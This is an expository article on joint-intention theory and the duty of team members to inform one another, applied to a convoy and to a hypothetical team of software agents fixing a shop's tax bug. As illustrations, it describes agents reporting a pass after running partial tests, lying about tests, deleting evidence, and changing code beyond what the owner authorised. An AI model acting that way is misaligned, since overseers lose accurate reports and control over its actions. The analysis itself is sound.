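# The duty to inform teammates in joint-intention theory, and whether it limits what an AI agent may do alone

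## Acting together, roles and acting alone

Joint-intention theory, which belongs partly to artificial intelligence and partly to the philosophy of action, is a formal account of what it means for two or more agents to be committed to a goal together. The computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes set it out in *On Acting Together* in 1990, using a logic of belief, action and time. A team here is any group with such a commitment, whether its members are people, programs or both. A member's role is that member's part of the shared activity.

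A team member who finds out something the others do not know, or sees something useful to do outside its role, must decide whether it may simply act or must speak to the others first. Joint-intention theory gives a definite answer for one case, that of a member who privately comes to believe that the shared goal is achieved or impossible. That member may stop working on the goal but remains committed to letting the others know.

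The question is a practical one for AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a long series of their own actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a 2026 explanation of the company's document on how its models should behave, says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the missing details itself and carefully control the effects of its actions on the outside world. These requirements conflict when a missing detail affects someone else's work.

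### Traffic and convoys

Drivers in ordinary traffic move at the same time and follow signs and rules that keep them out of each other's way, but they are not a team. Drivers in a convoy are a team, even if every car moves exactly as it would have in traffic. Tambe (1997), whose software for agent teams draws on the theory, repeated this contrast because so much of the literature overlooked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a similar example from John Searle, in which dancers who run to a shelter in a park as part of a performance are acting together, but people scattered about the park who make the same run because it starts to rain are not.

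Since the movements match, the difference may lie in what the participants intend. Levesque and colleagues built the convoy example to show that it is not enough for each participant to intend to do a part and for all of them to know this about each other. They found essentially that view in the work of Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, and of Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner.

Two drivers, A and B, are travelling together, with A leading until B knows the way home. Each intends this, knows that the other intends it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. So A can count on B to do B's part as long as A does A's, and vice versa.

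A may then realise that A does not know where B lives after all. A now believes that leading B home is impossible, and a rational agent gives up a goal it believes to be impossible. Nothing in the arrangement then stops A from driving away and leaving B behind, puzzled. Alternatively, B may recognise a street and know the rest of the way. B then considers the job finished and may pull over, whatever A makes of it.

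As Levesque and colleagues put it, "Individual intentions do not a convoy make." Even considerate drivers can fail to stay together, and this can happen when neither has discovered anything, because each thinks the other might have. For example, A makes a turn, and B wrongly concludes that A is lost and makes other plans for getting home. Or B pulls over with engine trouble, and A concludes that B now knows the way and drives on. Even if A would have stopped, B cannot be sure of that, so B may keep driving a failing car for fear that A will think B is leaving the convoy. Doubts of this kind can multiply without end.

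This second half of the argument is the more important one. A private habit of courtesy in each driver would solve the problem of the speeding leader, but it would prevent the misreadings only if each driver could rely on the other's courtesy, and then the two would have more than matching intentions.

In a working convoy, A signals when it is time to start. The drivers keep each other in sight, neither pulls over without telling the other, and A does nothing that A believes would make B's intention impossible to carry out. B signals once B knows the way. Until then, A assumes that B is still following, which is safe only because B is committed to signalling when there is something to report. The drivers do not have to negotiate any of this. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of acting together that would imply all of these behaviours.

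Searle objected to Tuomela and Miller on different grounds. He imagined business-school graduates who believe in the invisible hand and who each pursue their own profit as their part in helping humanity. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, yet they are not cooperating. This objection concerns what people intend at the outset. In the convoy example, the two drivers do want the same thing at first, and the trouble starts later, when one of them privately discovers something or suspects that the other has, so the convoy is the better guide to when a member may act alone.

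Signalling and keeping one another in sight take effort. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argued that agents accept this overhead because it lets them share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. Where those failures matter little, looser coordination, like that of drivers in ordinary traffic, may be enough. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes software agents that keep no beliefs about one another. Each looks at a shared piece of work, measures what is wrong with it locally (the "pressure") and acts to reduce that pressure. If the parts of the work are separable, or affect each other only within limits, the overall pressure falls too. Such agents are less transparent, however, because they give no account of why they acted or of what the others are committed to.

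### From goals to persistent goals

The theory of teams grew out of a theory of single agents. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed intention as a choice of what to bring about and a commitment to it, and they defined the commitment by stating when the agent may drop its goal. They meant their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to human action. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, stresses the first use, in which the logic is a tool for the designer and the agent need not reason in it. A program can have beliefs and goals here in the sense of John McCarthy's test, which Creel also cites. Under that test, ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

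By extending the account to groups, Levesque and colleagues also wanted to predict what cooperating agents will say to each other, including the "OK" and "uh-huh" of ordinary talk. They took these to be attempts to set up and maintain shared beliefs. To make these predictions, they needed four notions.

**Belief**, written (BEL x p), means that agent x believes p. In this logic, a possible world is a complete course of events through time, and x believes p when p holds in every world x considers possible. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, but they need not be complete or true.

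**Goal**, written (GOAL x p), means that p holds in every course of events x has chosen. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, call this operator "choice", which describes it better. All the chosen courses must be ones x believes possible. Oddly, this means that a leader who is certain the trip will burn petrol has burning petrol as a "goal". The convoy story depends on another result. If x believes that p will never come about, then p holds in no course x believes possible, so x cannot choose a course where p holds and cannot have p as a goal. Consistency therefore requires x to give up a goal it believes impossible, whatever x's character.

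**Mutual belief**, written (MB x y p), means that x and y both believe p, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. The 1990 definitions cover two agents; a larger team needs the same thing among all its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has a plain example of the gap between the bottom level and the whole stack. Every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know. (The encyclopedia reserves "mutual knowledge" for the bottom level and calls the whole stack "common knowledge", so mutual belief in the team theory corresponds to its "common" notion, with belief in place of knowledge.)

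The **persistent goal** is the theory's model of individual commitment. An agent with a persistent goal believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will go on wanting it until the agent believes that p has come true, that p never will, or that the reason for wanting it has gone. In the notation, with q for the reason and EXIT for the three beliefs that can end the commitment:

```
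(PGOAL x p q)  =  (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
                  ∧ (UNTIL (EXIT x p q) (GOAL x ◇p))

(EXIT x p q)   =  (BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)
```

Here ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. UNTIL takes two statements and means that the second stays true until the first becomes true. If A is leading B home because B must be there for a delivery, p is the completed trip and q is the delivery.

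The three ways out of a persistent goal work differently. If x comes to believe that p is impossible, x must drop the goal, for the consistency reason just given. If x comes to believe that p has been achieved, x no longer has a persistent goal, because the opening clause requires x to believe that p is false. If x comes to believe that q is false, x may drop the goal or keep it.

Levesque and colleagues describe an agent of this kind as "fanatically" committed, and they concede that a better version would let it abandon a goal that clashed with a more important one. Munindar Singh found other faults, which Creel and colleagues describe and try to repair. In the original theory, an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row, because having just done it, the agent no longer believes it undone. Singh also objected to a theorem by which, under certain assumptions, a persistent goal comes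 true whether or not the agent does anything. These are real defects in an account of intention, but they do not change the conditions for dropping a goal, which the team theory builds on. Later work has kept those conditions too. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that modern approaches offer more usable formalisms without challenging the core idea of persistent goals.

The definition shows where the convoy breaks down. Suppose A and B each have a persistent goal that the trip be completed, and they mutually believe that both have it. When A finds that the trip is impossible, A's persistent goal ends, and the condition that ends it doesn't involve B. The mutual belief ends at the same moment, because it required A to believe that A had the goal, and agents in this logic always know their own goals. But B has noticed nothing and still believes everything B believed before. The theory's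 formal definition of a joint goal is meant to fix this problem.

### A software team and four ways of acting alone

A convoy has only two members and little to do, so a second example will be useful. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop charges the wrong sales tax, and the owner assigns three software agents to get a corrected version onto the live site by Friday. The coding agent writes the correction, the testing agent runs the shop's full set of tests on it, and the release agent puts the tested version live. The owner, who is human, is as committed to the result as the agents are, so the team has four members. The owner is also the agents' principal, the person on whose behalf they act and who sets what they are authorized to do.

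The four members are a team if they are jointly committed to charging the right tax by Friday. The hand-offs alone do not make them one, since a timer could trigger those, and three programs that each watched a folder and reacted to new files would be coordinated only in the way that drivers in traffic are. The members also have an agreed plan, which sets out the steps and who does each one. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) treats plans as a form of joint commitment, but warns that a goal written down for machines to read may still be interpreted in incompatible ways or go out of date.

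A member of this team can act alone in four quite different ways.

Suppose the coding agent discovers that the outside service supplying the tax rates has corrected its own error, so the checkout page now charges the right amount. The coding agent closes its session without telling the testing agent, which then waits for code that will never arrive or wrongly concludes that the coding agent has crashed. The convoy example involves the same silent departure and misreading.

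An agent acting alone can change the agreed plan. The full set of tests takes five hours and Friday is close, so the testing agent runs only the tests that concern tax and reports a pass. The release agent takes "pass" to mean that the full set passed, as the plan required. Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose work on intention underlies much of this field, gives a more everyday example, in which two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They share a goal in a loose sense, but their plans cannot both be carried out.

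An agent acting alone can take over another member's part. For example, the release agent might run the tests itself after hearing nothing from the testing agent for an hour. This may save the release if the testing agent has failed, but if it is only slow, two sets of tests may now be writing to the same database and spoiling each other's results.

An agent can also add work that nobody asked for. The coding agent notices that customers often mistype their postcodes, which also leads to the wrong tax, so it rewrites the address form as well as the tax calculation. The change serves the shared goal, but the testing agent's tests may not cover the new code, and the owner has authorized only a correction to the tax.

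An agent that stops has concluded that the goal is finished. An agent that changes the plan, takes over a part or adds work normally believes the goal is still open and is still pursuing it, so none of the conditions for dropping a persistent goal is met. Any of these four actions is unilateral when the member affects the shared activity without the team's knowledge or agreement. Taking over a part and adding work are also beyond-role initiative, which is action a member takes outside its role to serve the shared goal. Such initiative need not be unilateral. The coding agent, for example, could have described the postcode problem to the other three and waited for an answer before changing the form.

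## The joint persistent goal

An agent always knows when it has given up one of its own goals, but a team may not, because one member can learn that the goal is finished while the others keep pursuing it. Levesque and colleagues began with a definition that ignores this difference, and its failure explains the form of their final definition.

### The team as a single agent

The first attempt to define a joint persistent goal takes the definition of an individual persistent goal and replaces belief with mutual belief throughout. It also replaces the individual's goal with a **mutual goal** (MG), the members' mutual belief that each of them wants p to come true.

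```
(MG x y p)     =  (MB x y (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p))

First attempt:
(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p)
                  ∧ (UNTIL (CLOSED x y p q) (MG x y p))

(CLOSED x y p q)  =  (MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)
```

CLOSED lists the three mutual beliefs that can end the joint goal. In words, x and y mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be. They will continue to mutually believe that they both want it until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer holds.

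This seems to be what the convoy lacked, since the shared goal now lasts until both drivers agree that the trip is over. But Henry Kautz pointed out a flaw. If A alone discovers that the trip is impossible, A must drop the goal, and the mutual goal ends too. Under the last clause, the mutual goal was supposed to last until the drivers reached a mutual belief about the trip, and they have not reached one, so the clause is false. Since the clause was a claim about the future, it was already false when the drivers set out, and A and B were never jointly committed.

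The definition therefore requires an agent to go on wanting what it believes impossible, which no rational agent can do. Only pairs in which neither member ever finds out first could meet it. Stone (2005), in the university course slides *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, pairs this proposal with the one that the convoy example refutes. It is too weak to require only intentions that the members know about, and too strong to require that those intentions, and mutual knowledge of them, last until everyone knows the activity is over.

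Levesque and colleagues rejected the alternative of letting the joint goal lapse whenever the mutual belief in it lapses. Any uncertainty about another member would then dissolve the agreement, and the convoy would again break up as soon as B misread one of A's turns. They needed a commitment that would let one member stop pursuing the goal without releasing that member from all obligation to the others.

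### The weak goal

Their solution was to lower what members may assume about one another. A member need not still have p as a goal. It need only be in a state they call a **weak goal**, written WG:

```
(WG x y p)  =  at least one of these cases:

    still open:   ¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
    achieved:     (BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))
    impossible:   (BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))
```

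In the first case, x is still working toward the goal, does not believe that p is true, and wants it to be. In the second, x believes that p is true and wants x and y to mutually believe this. In the third, x believes that p will never be true and wants x and y to mutually believe that.

No member can be in two of these cases at once. An agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe both that p is true and that p is false from now on, and an agent that believes p will never be true cannot have p as a goal. A member can be in none of the cases, though. For example, the coding agent in the online shop has no weak goal if it loses interest in the tax correction while believing it still possible, or if it believes the tax is already right and does not care whether the testing agent finds out.

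Some goals can be achieved and then undone. The checkout page might charge the right tax on Thursday morning and the wrong tax again by noon. Levesque and colleagues say that for such goals, strictly speaking, the member should aim at a mutual belief that p *had been* true.

The 1990 definition does not cover a member who privately believes that q, the reason for the goal, no longer holds. Smith and Cohen's 1996 paper, *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, gives a four-case version, called "weak achievement goal", that includes this case.

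### The final definition

The final definition replaces the mutual goal in the last clause of the first attempt with a **weak mutual goal** (WMG) and changes nothing else.

```
(WMG x y p)    =  (MB x y (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p))

(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p)
                  ∧ (UNTIL (CLOSED x y p q) (WMG x y p))
```

CLOSED means the same as in the first attempt. Let x be the coding agent, y the testing agent and p the correct tax on the live site. The two have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that the tax is still wrong and that both want it right. Until they mutually believe that the matter is closed in one of the three ways, they must also mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal.

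So the definition requires each member to actually want p at the start, but it requires less later. If the coding agent then hears nothing for an hour, it may assume only that the testing agent is either still working or trying to report that the goal is finished. It need not consider that the testing agent may have found something out and left, which was the possibility that kept B driving a failing car.

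The condition is also demanding because it requires mutual belief. If one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. Nor is there one if a party merely believes that the other thinks it has such suspicions. Levesque and colleagues apply this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways of verifying compliance because suspicion would otherwise destroy the mutual belief. They admit that the definition specifies what a joint commitment is but offers no way to recognise a real one or detect deception.

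### What follows for each member

Levesque and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the joint goal to the individual one. They leave out q in both, and the arrow means "implies".

```
Theorem 1:  (JPG x x p)  ≡  (PGOAL x p)
Theorem 2:  (JPG x y p)  →  (PGOAL x p) ∧ (PGOAL y p)
```

By Theorem 1, an agent that is jointly committed with itself has a persistent goal. An agent that believes p also believes that it believes p, and so on, so mutual belief with oneself is ordinary belief. The last clause of the definition then requires x to have a weak goal until x believes p is true or impossible. Before then x believes neither, so only the first case of the weak goal can apply, in which x wants p. Since x has no teammates, it does not try to inform anyone. The definition therefore generalises the individual one, but the first attempt also reduces to the individual case, so the theorem is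 no reason to prefer the later definition.

Theorem 2 is the more useful result. It shows that the testing agent keeps its goal until it believes that the tax is right or never will be. At any later moment when the testing agent believes neither, the two agents cannot mutually believe either, since a mutual belief would include the testing agent's own. The last clause is therefore still in force, and the testing agent still has a weak goal. Two of the three cases of a weak goal require a belief that the testing agent lacks, so it must be in the first case and still want the tax to be right.

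John Searle asked where individual intentions come from in joint action. He held that a joint intention is not a sum of individual ones, but that only individuals can act. In a joint persistent goal, the individual commitments follow from the joint one, whereas in Grosz and Sidner's account the joint commitment follows from the individual ones.

Each member acquires the whole of p as its goal. The testing agent's goal is therefore the correct tax on the live site, not just finished tests. Having this goal does not settle how much of the work toward p the testing agent may do.

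Theorem 2 also implies that a member won't quit on suspicion alone, because suspecting that the other has given up, or that the other suspects *it* of giving up, is not a belief about p. An agent will keep working even when it thinks its partner is about to explain why the goal must be dropped. Levesque and colleagues concede that this looks odd but give two reasons why it is rational. First, the agent's wasted effort is limited, because the partner is committed to speaking up. Second, if members quit at the first doubt, the project would collapse, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each make the safer choice end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

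### Joint intention

A joint persistent goal concerns a state of the world, and it does not matter how that state comes about. If the outside service that supplies the tax rates corrects its own error, the goal of charging the right tax has been achieved, although the team did nothing. To intend an *action* is to want more than that. For a single agent, Levesque and colleagues define intention as a persistent goal to have done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it, so doing it by accident does not count. **Joint intention**, written JI, extends this to two agents:

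```
(INTEND x a q)  =  (PGOAL x (DONE x S?;a) q)
    where S  =  [UNTIL (DONE x a) (BEL x (DOING x a))]

(JI x y a q)    =  (JPG x y (DONE x y T?;a) q)
    where T  =  [UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a))]
```

The question mark turns S and T into tests that must hold as action a begins. Under the definition of joint intention, x and y are jointly committed to having done a together and to having mutually believed throughout that they were doing it. If the agents jointly intend to install a corrected version, the outside service cannot do this for them, though its repair may remove their reason for doing it.

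Because the mutual belief must last for the whole action, the definition predicts that agents will talk during the work as well as at the end. They would say "Ready" at the start, signal whenever the turn passes from one to the other, and occasionally reassure each other to maintain their initial mutual belief.

Most joint actions have parts that belong to different agents, and a joint intention to do the whole does not give each agent an unconditional intention to do its own part. When two people jointly intend to lift a piano, for example, neither intends to lift one end regardless of what the other does, since lifting alone would be useless or harmful. An agent that finds its partner's part impossible may refuse to do its own, even if it still could.

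### Asking and agreeing

A joint goal begins with mutual beliefs. Agents in each other's presence can sometimes form these beliefs by observation, but otherwise they have to communicate. Smith and Cohen wanted a message language for software agents in which every type of message has an exact meaning, and they started from the premise that agents send messages to form, run and disband teams.

Joint-intention theory treats each message as an attempt, which has an ultimate goal and a minimum result that the sender is committed to. If I ask you to open a door and you refuse, I have failed in my ultimate goal, but I have made my request and need not repeat it. If I think you did not hear me, I have not achieved even the minimum, and I must try again.

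In a **request**, the ultimate goal is that y do action a and that y be committed to doing it because x wants it done. The minimum result is that y takes it as mutually believed that x has a commitment of its own, the **persistent weak achievement goal** or PWAG. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, define it by four cases. Agent x has a PWAG towards y, for goal p and reason q, if at least one row of this table is true of x:

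| What x believes | What x has as a persistent goal |
|---|---|
| x does not believe p | p |
| x believes p | (MB x y p) |
| x believes □¬p | (MB x y □¬p) |
| x believes ¬q | (MB x y ¬q) |

This is the four-case weak goal with each ordinary goal replaced by a persistent one. An agent in this state is committed to p. If it comes to believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer called for, it is instead committed to making that belief mutual with y.

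The requester has this commitment as soon as it asks, before any reply. The proof assumes that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent that wants another to believe something also wants the other to *know* it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, a sincere agent that wants another agent to believe in its commitment must have the commitment. Sincere agents can still be mistaken and can pass on their mistakes.

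The agent that receives the request has no obligations yet. It may **confirm** by asserting that it has a matching PWAG that depends on the requester's, or **refuse** by asserting that it will never have such a commitment. Smith and Cohen prove that a request followed by a confirmation produces a joint persistent goal, in which the requester's commitment takes the place of q. A refusal releases the requester from its obligations to that agent, though the requester may still try to get the action done another way.

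Smith and colleagues compare binding the requester first with two alternatives. The message standard of FIPA, a body that set specifications for software agents, based a request on the requester's intentions alone, so a requester that dropped its intention did not have to tell anyone. A standing offer, of the form "if you tell me you want this done, I will do it", also leaves both sides uncommitted for longer. The offering agent need not announce that the offer has lapsed, so the other agent cannot be sure it still holds while thinking it over. If the other agent accepts too late, the offering agent must say that it can no longer do the action. Smith and colleagues consider teams that form in this way more fragile, but they find this kind of offer closer to what people mean by the word.

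### A joint goal from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent asks the testing agent to run all the tests on the tax correction, and let p now mean that the testing agent has run them. The table follows the order of events in Smith and Cohen's theorems.

| Moment | Coding agent | Testing agent | State of the joint goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Believes p false and wants p | Has no commitment | None |
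| The coding agent sends the request | Has a PWAG towards the testing agent | May confirm or refuse | None yet |
| The testing agent confirms | Has p as a persistent goal | Has p as a persistent goal | Joint persistent goal begins |
| The tests finish, and only the testing agent knows | Still believes p false and still has p as a goal | Believes p, drops p as a goal and is committed to making p mutually believed | Joint persistent goal ends; weak mutual goal remains |
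| The testing agent reports, and the coding agent believes the report | Believes p, drops p as a goal and is committed to making p mutually believed | Is still committed to making p mutually believed, as it cannot yet tell whether the coding agent believed the report | Weak mutual goal remains |
| The coding agent replies that it believes the report | Has no commitment left | Has no commitment left | Both mutually believe p, and the team disbands |

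The joint persistent goal ends in the fourth row, because the definition requires both agents to want p and to believe it false, and the testing agent no longer does either. But the joint goal did hold in the third row, so its last clause, which concerns what happens afterward, was true then. The weak mutual goal must therefore continue until there is mutual belief. Under the first attempt at a definition, the full mutual goal would have had to continue through the fourth row. That is impossible, so there would have been no joint goal in the third row either.

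The coding agent cannot see the change when it happens. In *Support for Groups Within A Formal Semantics for Proxy Communicative Acts*, Huber, Kumar and colleagues build mutual belief from two one-sided beliefs, in which each party believes that the two of them mutually believe something. The coding agent still believes that the two agents share the mutual belief that both want p, but the testing agent no longer does. The paper also extends the definitions from pairs to groups, counting a group as believing something when every member believes it.

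### What the authors assume

The results depend on strong assumptions about the agents. Levesque and colleagues assume perfect introspection, meaning that an agent always knows what it believes and what its goals are. Without this, a member could believe the goal was finished, fail to notice that it believed this, and never try to tell anyone.

They also assume, for simplicity, that an agent that comes to think p is unachievable never changes its mind. A real testing agent might decide at noon that the Friday deadline was impossible and find at one o'clock that it was not. For that hour, it would have been committed to spreading a belief that it later dropped.

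An agent can also change its mind by giving up a goal that it still believes is open and worth having. Smith and Cohen admit that this cannot count as a violation of the joint commitment under the theory, which implies instead that there was no joint commitment to begin with. The final definition solves Kautz's problem for a member who makes a discovery, but the problem remains for a member who deserts, because desertion still makes the last clause false from the start. Huber and colleagues use a later version of the persistent goal, in which the agent must *know* that it will keep the goal until one of the exit conditions holds. This ties the commitment more closely to the agent's present state of mind, but it does not help with desertion, because an agent that is going to desert cannot know that it will stay.

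The assumption most open to doubt is that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief. It excludes cases where a member discovers that it cannot communicate with the others, and it restricts joint goals to matters on which the members will eventually agree. Levesque and colleagues suggest that q can soften this assumption, for example by including an expiry date. Smith and colleagues' proofs require that the message channel is reliable, that the agents are sincere, and that each agent believes both.

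Mutual belief is hard to achieve in practice, and Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that agents can act jointly without it. In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp that her forces are too weak to attack. She knows that General Z will reach the same hill at noon the next day, so she lays traps to block the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier to tell him about them, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false message that the enemy has captured General Z, and she concludes that the plan has failed. General Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The two generals have won together, but they never had a mutual belief about what they were doing, because General Z did not know there was an enemy before noon and General Y believed from 11:30 that he would never come.

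The generals did have what Friedenberg and Halpern call action-stamped common belief. Each general, *when acting*, believed that the other would act as planned at the right time, that the other would believe the same when acting, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern show that this is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, and that agents need ordinary mutual belief only when they must act simultaneously.

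The generals never had a joint persistent goal under the 1990 definition, so the example refutes the view that people can succeed together only with full mutual belief. It is weaker as an objection to the theory's account of commitment, because Friedenberg and Halpern leave "joint behaviour" undefined and their condition applies only while an agent is acting for the group. Once General Y has laid her traps, the condition requires nothing more of her, even when she comes to believe that the plan has failed. A joint persistent goal would have committed her to telling General Z, and the attempt might have revealed that the message was false.

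## The duty to inform, and what discharges it

A member that privately discovers that the shared goal is finished no longer has that goal but still has a weak goal. The duty to inform follows from the last clause of the joint persistent goal, so Levesque and colleagues did not add a rule about communication.

### Deriving the duty

Suppose the coding agent alone comes to believe that nobody can get the right tax onto the live site by Friday. It drops the goal p and the joint persistent goal ends, but each member must still have a weak goal until the team mutually believes that the matter is closed. An agent that believes p is impossible can have a weak goal only by wanting the team to mutually believe that p is impossible. The coding agent must therefore keep wanting this until it happens, which makes it a persistent goal. This is Theorem 3, and Theorem 4 is the corresponding result for an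 agent that believes p has been achieved.

```
Theorem 3:  (JPG x y p) ∧ ...  →
            (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p)]
                   [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ ¬(MB x y □¬p)  →  (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))])

Theorem 4:  (JPG x y p) ∧ ...  →
            (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p)]
                   [(BEL x p) ∧ ¬(MB x y p)  →  (PGOAL x (MB x y p))])
```

The dots stand for a condition that keeps x from changing its mind about p. Without it the theorems would fail, because an agent that later came to think the deadline could be met would no longer have an impossibility to report.

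To apply this to the convoy, Levesque and colleagues describe the trip as a loop: while B does not know the way home, A leads and B follows. B "knows the way" if there is some route that B believes to be the way home. The loop has just ended in exactly those situations where B knows the way, perhaps after no rounds at all. So if B believes that B knows the way, B also believes that the trip is complete, and Theorem 4 yields Theorem 5:

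```
Theorem 5:  (JPG x y (done-convoy x y)) ∧ ...  →
            (UNTIL [(MB x y (done-convoy x y)) ∨ (MB x y □¬(done-convoy x y))]
                   [(BEL y (know-way y)) ∧ ¬(MB x y (know-way y))
                        →  (PGOAL y (MB x y (know-way y)))])
```

Here x is A and y is B. If B recognises a street, B cannot simply turn off for home, because B is still committed to establishing mutual belief with A that B knows the way, for example by signalling. Theorem 3 covers the other failure, in which A realises that A does not know where B lives.

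The duty also helps drivers who have discovered nothing. If B stops with engine trouble and gives no signal, A can infer that B has not learned the way, since B would have been committed to signalling that. In the failed convoy, A could not tell what the same stop meant. Other good habits, such as keeping each other in sight, require a joint intention. They do not follow from Theorem 5, because the joint goal covers only completing the loop.

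### What counts as informing

Theorems 3 and 4 commit a member to bringing about mutual belief but do not mention messages. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, note that the theory sets no precise policy for reaching mutual belief, so designers have had to choose one. Jennings's agents announced success as soon as they believed the goal had been achieved, while Tambe's STEAM system first weighed the drawbacks of sending a message against those of leaving teammates uninformed.

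Sending a message does not by itself discharge the duty. If the coding agent writes "impossible" in a log that nobody opens, it has changed nobody's beliefs and its commitment stands. A message that arrives may also fail, because the recipient may not believe it. In Smith and Cohen's message language, a successful assertion makes it mutually known only that the *sender* believes the content, so the testing agent's report did not disband the team until the coding agent replied. In *Confirmations and Joint Action* (1991), Cohen and Levesque likewise use joint intention to explain why people working on a task together confirm so much of what they hear.

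In a team of three or more, even messages that everyone receives and believes may not be enough to discharge the duty. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each sees the other's mud, so each already knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks her own forehead may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. Their father removes this doubt by announcing to the whole group that at least one child is muddy. He then asks whether any child can prove that they are muddy. Both say no, and each can work out from the other's answer that their own forehead is muddy. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the others noticing, they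 could not have worked this out.

If a coding agent writes separately to the testing agent and the release agent, it informs both of them but doesn't create a mutual belief in the team, because neither recipient knows that the other knows.

Visible evidence can make messages unnecessary. Levesque and colleagues exempt members who are present together when the goal is achieved. Pynadath and Tambe consider a team in which every member can observe the full state of the world and all of them know this. Such a team mutually believes it has succeeded as soon as it does. Where members see less, an informative action can replace a message. Halpern and Moses describe a computing equivalent, in which processors base their knowledge on a common memory, so whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. A shared status page comes close to this, but only if every member reads it and counts on the others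 to read it.

Levesque and colleagues also conclude that a party that has done what a contract requires must still be prepared to show the other party that it has. They think this is why most contracts specify something tangible to hand over, and why a contract that obliged a party only to think about a topic would seem odd. This requires more than sending a report. If the shop owner would not take the coding agent's word that the tax is right, the agent needs something the owner can inspect, such as the receipt from a test purchase.

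### Late, mistaken and false reports

The theorems commit the member to bringing about mutual belief at some future time, but they set no deadline. Suppose the coding agent learns on Tuesday that the outside service has corrected the tax. It may report this at once, work on something else and report on Thursday, or cancel the release agent's slot on the live site first and explain afterwards. The UNTIL clause adds no deadline, because it is true even if its end point never comes, as long as the agent never drops the goal. An agent that always meant to report and never did would satisfy both theorems. The theorem that Singh criticised, that persistent goals eventually come true, would exclude such an agent only under further assumptions, and it sets no deadline either.

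The duty does rule out permanent concealment, because an agent's goals must be consistent. An agent that wants the team to reach mutual belief cannot also choose a course of events in which it believes the team never will. The coding agent would violate the duty if it deleted the only evidence so that the owner never found out, but not if it waited until Thursday.

The missing deadline is a serious gap, because the convoy depends on prompt signals. A could interpret B's silent stop only by assuming that B would already have signalled if B knew the way. If B may signal at any later time, A can't infer from B's silence what B knows now. A designer can put a time limit into the goal ("mutual belief within the hour") or adopt Jennings's policy of immediate announcement, but the theory requires neither.

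A second difficulty is that the duty depends on what the member believes, true or not. If the coding agent misreads a receipt and concludes that the tax is right, it is committed to telling its teammates so. If they accept the report, the team mutually believes something false, and the commitment ends while the site still charges the wrong tax. Smith and Cohen's sincerity assumption rules out only lies, so it does not prevent this.

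But the testing agent might dispute the report. Smith and Cohen discuss a model of conversation by Winograd and Flores in which one party can declare a task finished and the other can reject the declaration any number of times. If the coding agent accepts the correction, it must still have a weak goal, because the team does not yet mutually believe that the task is over. Since it now believes p is neither true nor impossible, it must want p again. It goes back to work without a new agreement.

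If neither agent gives way, the duty is never discharged. Levesque and colleagues suggest that the reason q can be defined so that it fails if the members have an unresolvable disagreement. When they mutually believe that q has failed, they have in effect agreed to dissolve the commitment, whatever the state of p.

A false report does not discharge the duty. Suppose the testing agent reports that the tests have run when it knows they have not. The two agents cannot mutually believe the report, because the testing agent does not believe it. So if the testing agent was ever jointly committed to running the tests, it still is. But the coding agent cannot tell that the report is false. It thinks the two of them mutually believe the tests have run, and it drops the goal. The theory classifies the lie correctly but does not protect the agent that believes it. This matters for language-model agents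 because some of their reports are false.

The hardest case for the definition is a teammate who cannot be reached. Suppose the coding agent believes both that p is impossible and that it will never be able to tell anyone. A rational agent cannot have a goal it believes will never be achieved, so the coding agent cannot have the goal of informing the team, and none of the three cases of the weak goal applies to it. The last clause of the joint goal is then false, and was false from the start. Kautz's objection to the first definition was that a private discovery could make it irrational to keep pursuing p. Here, a private discovery makes it irrational to keep trying to inform the team. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief.

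### The coordinated attack problem

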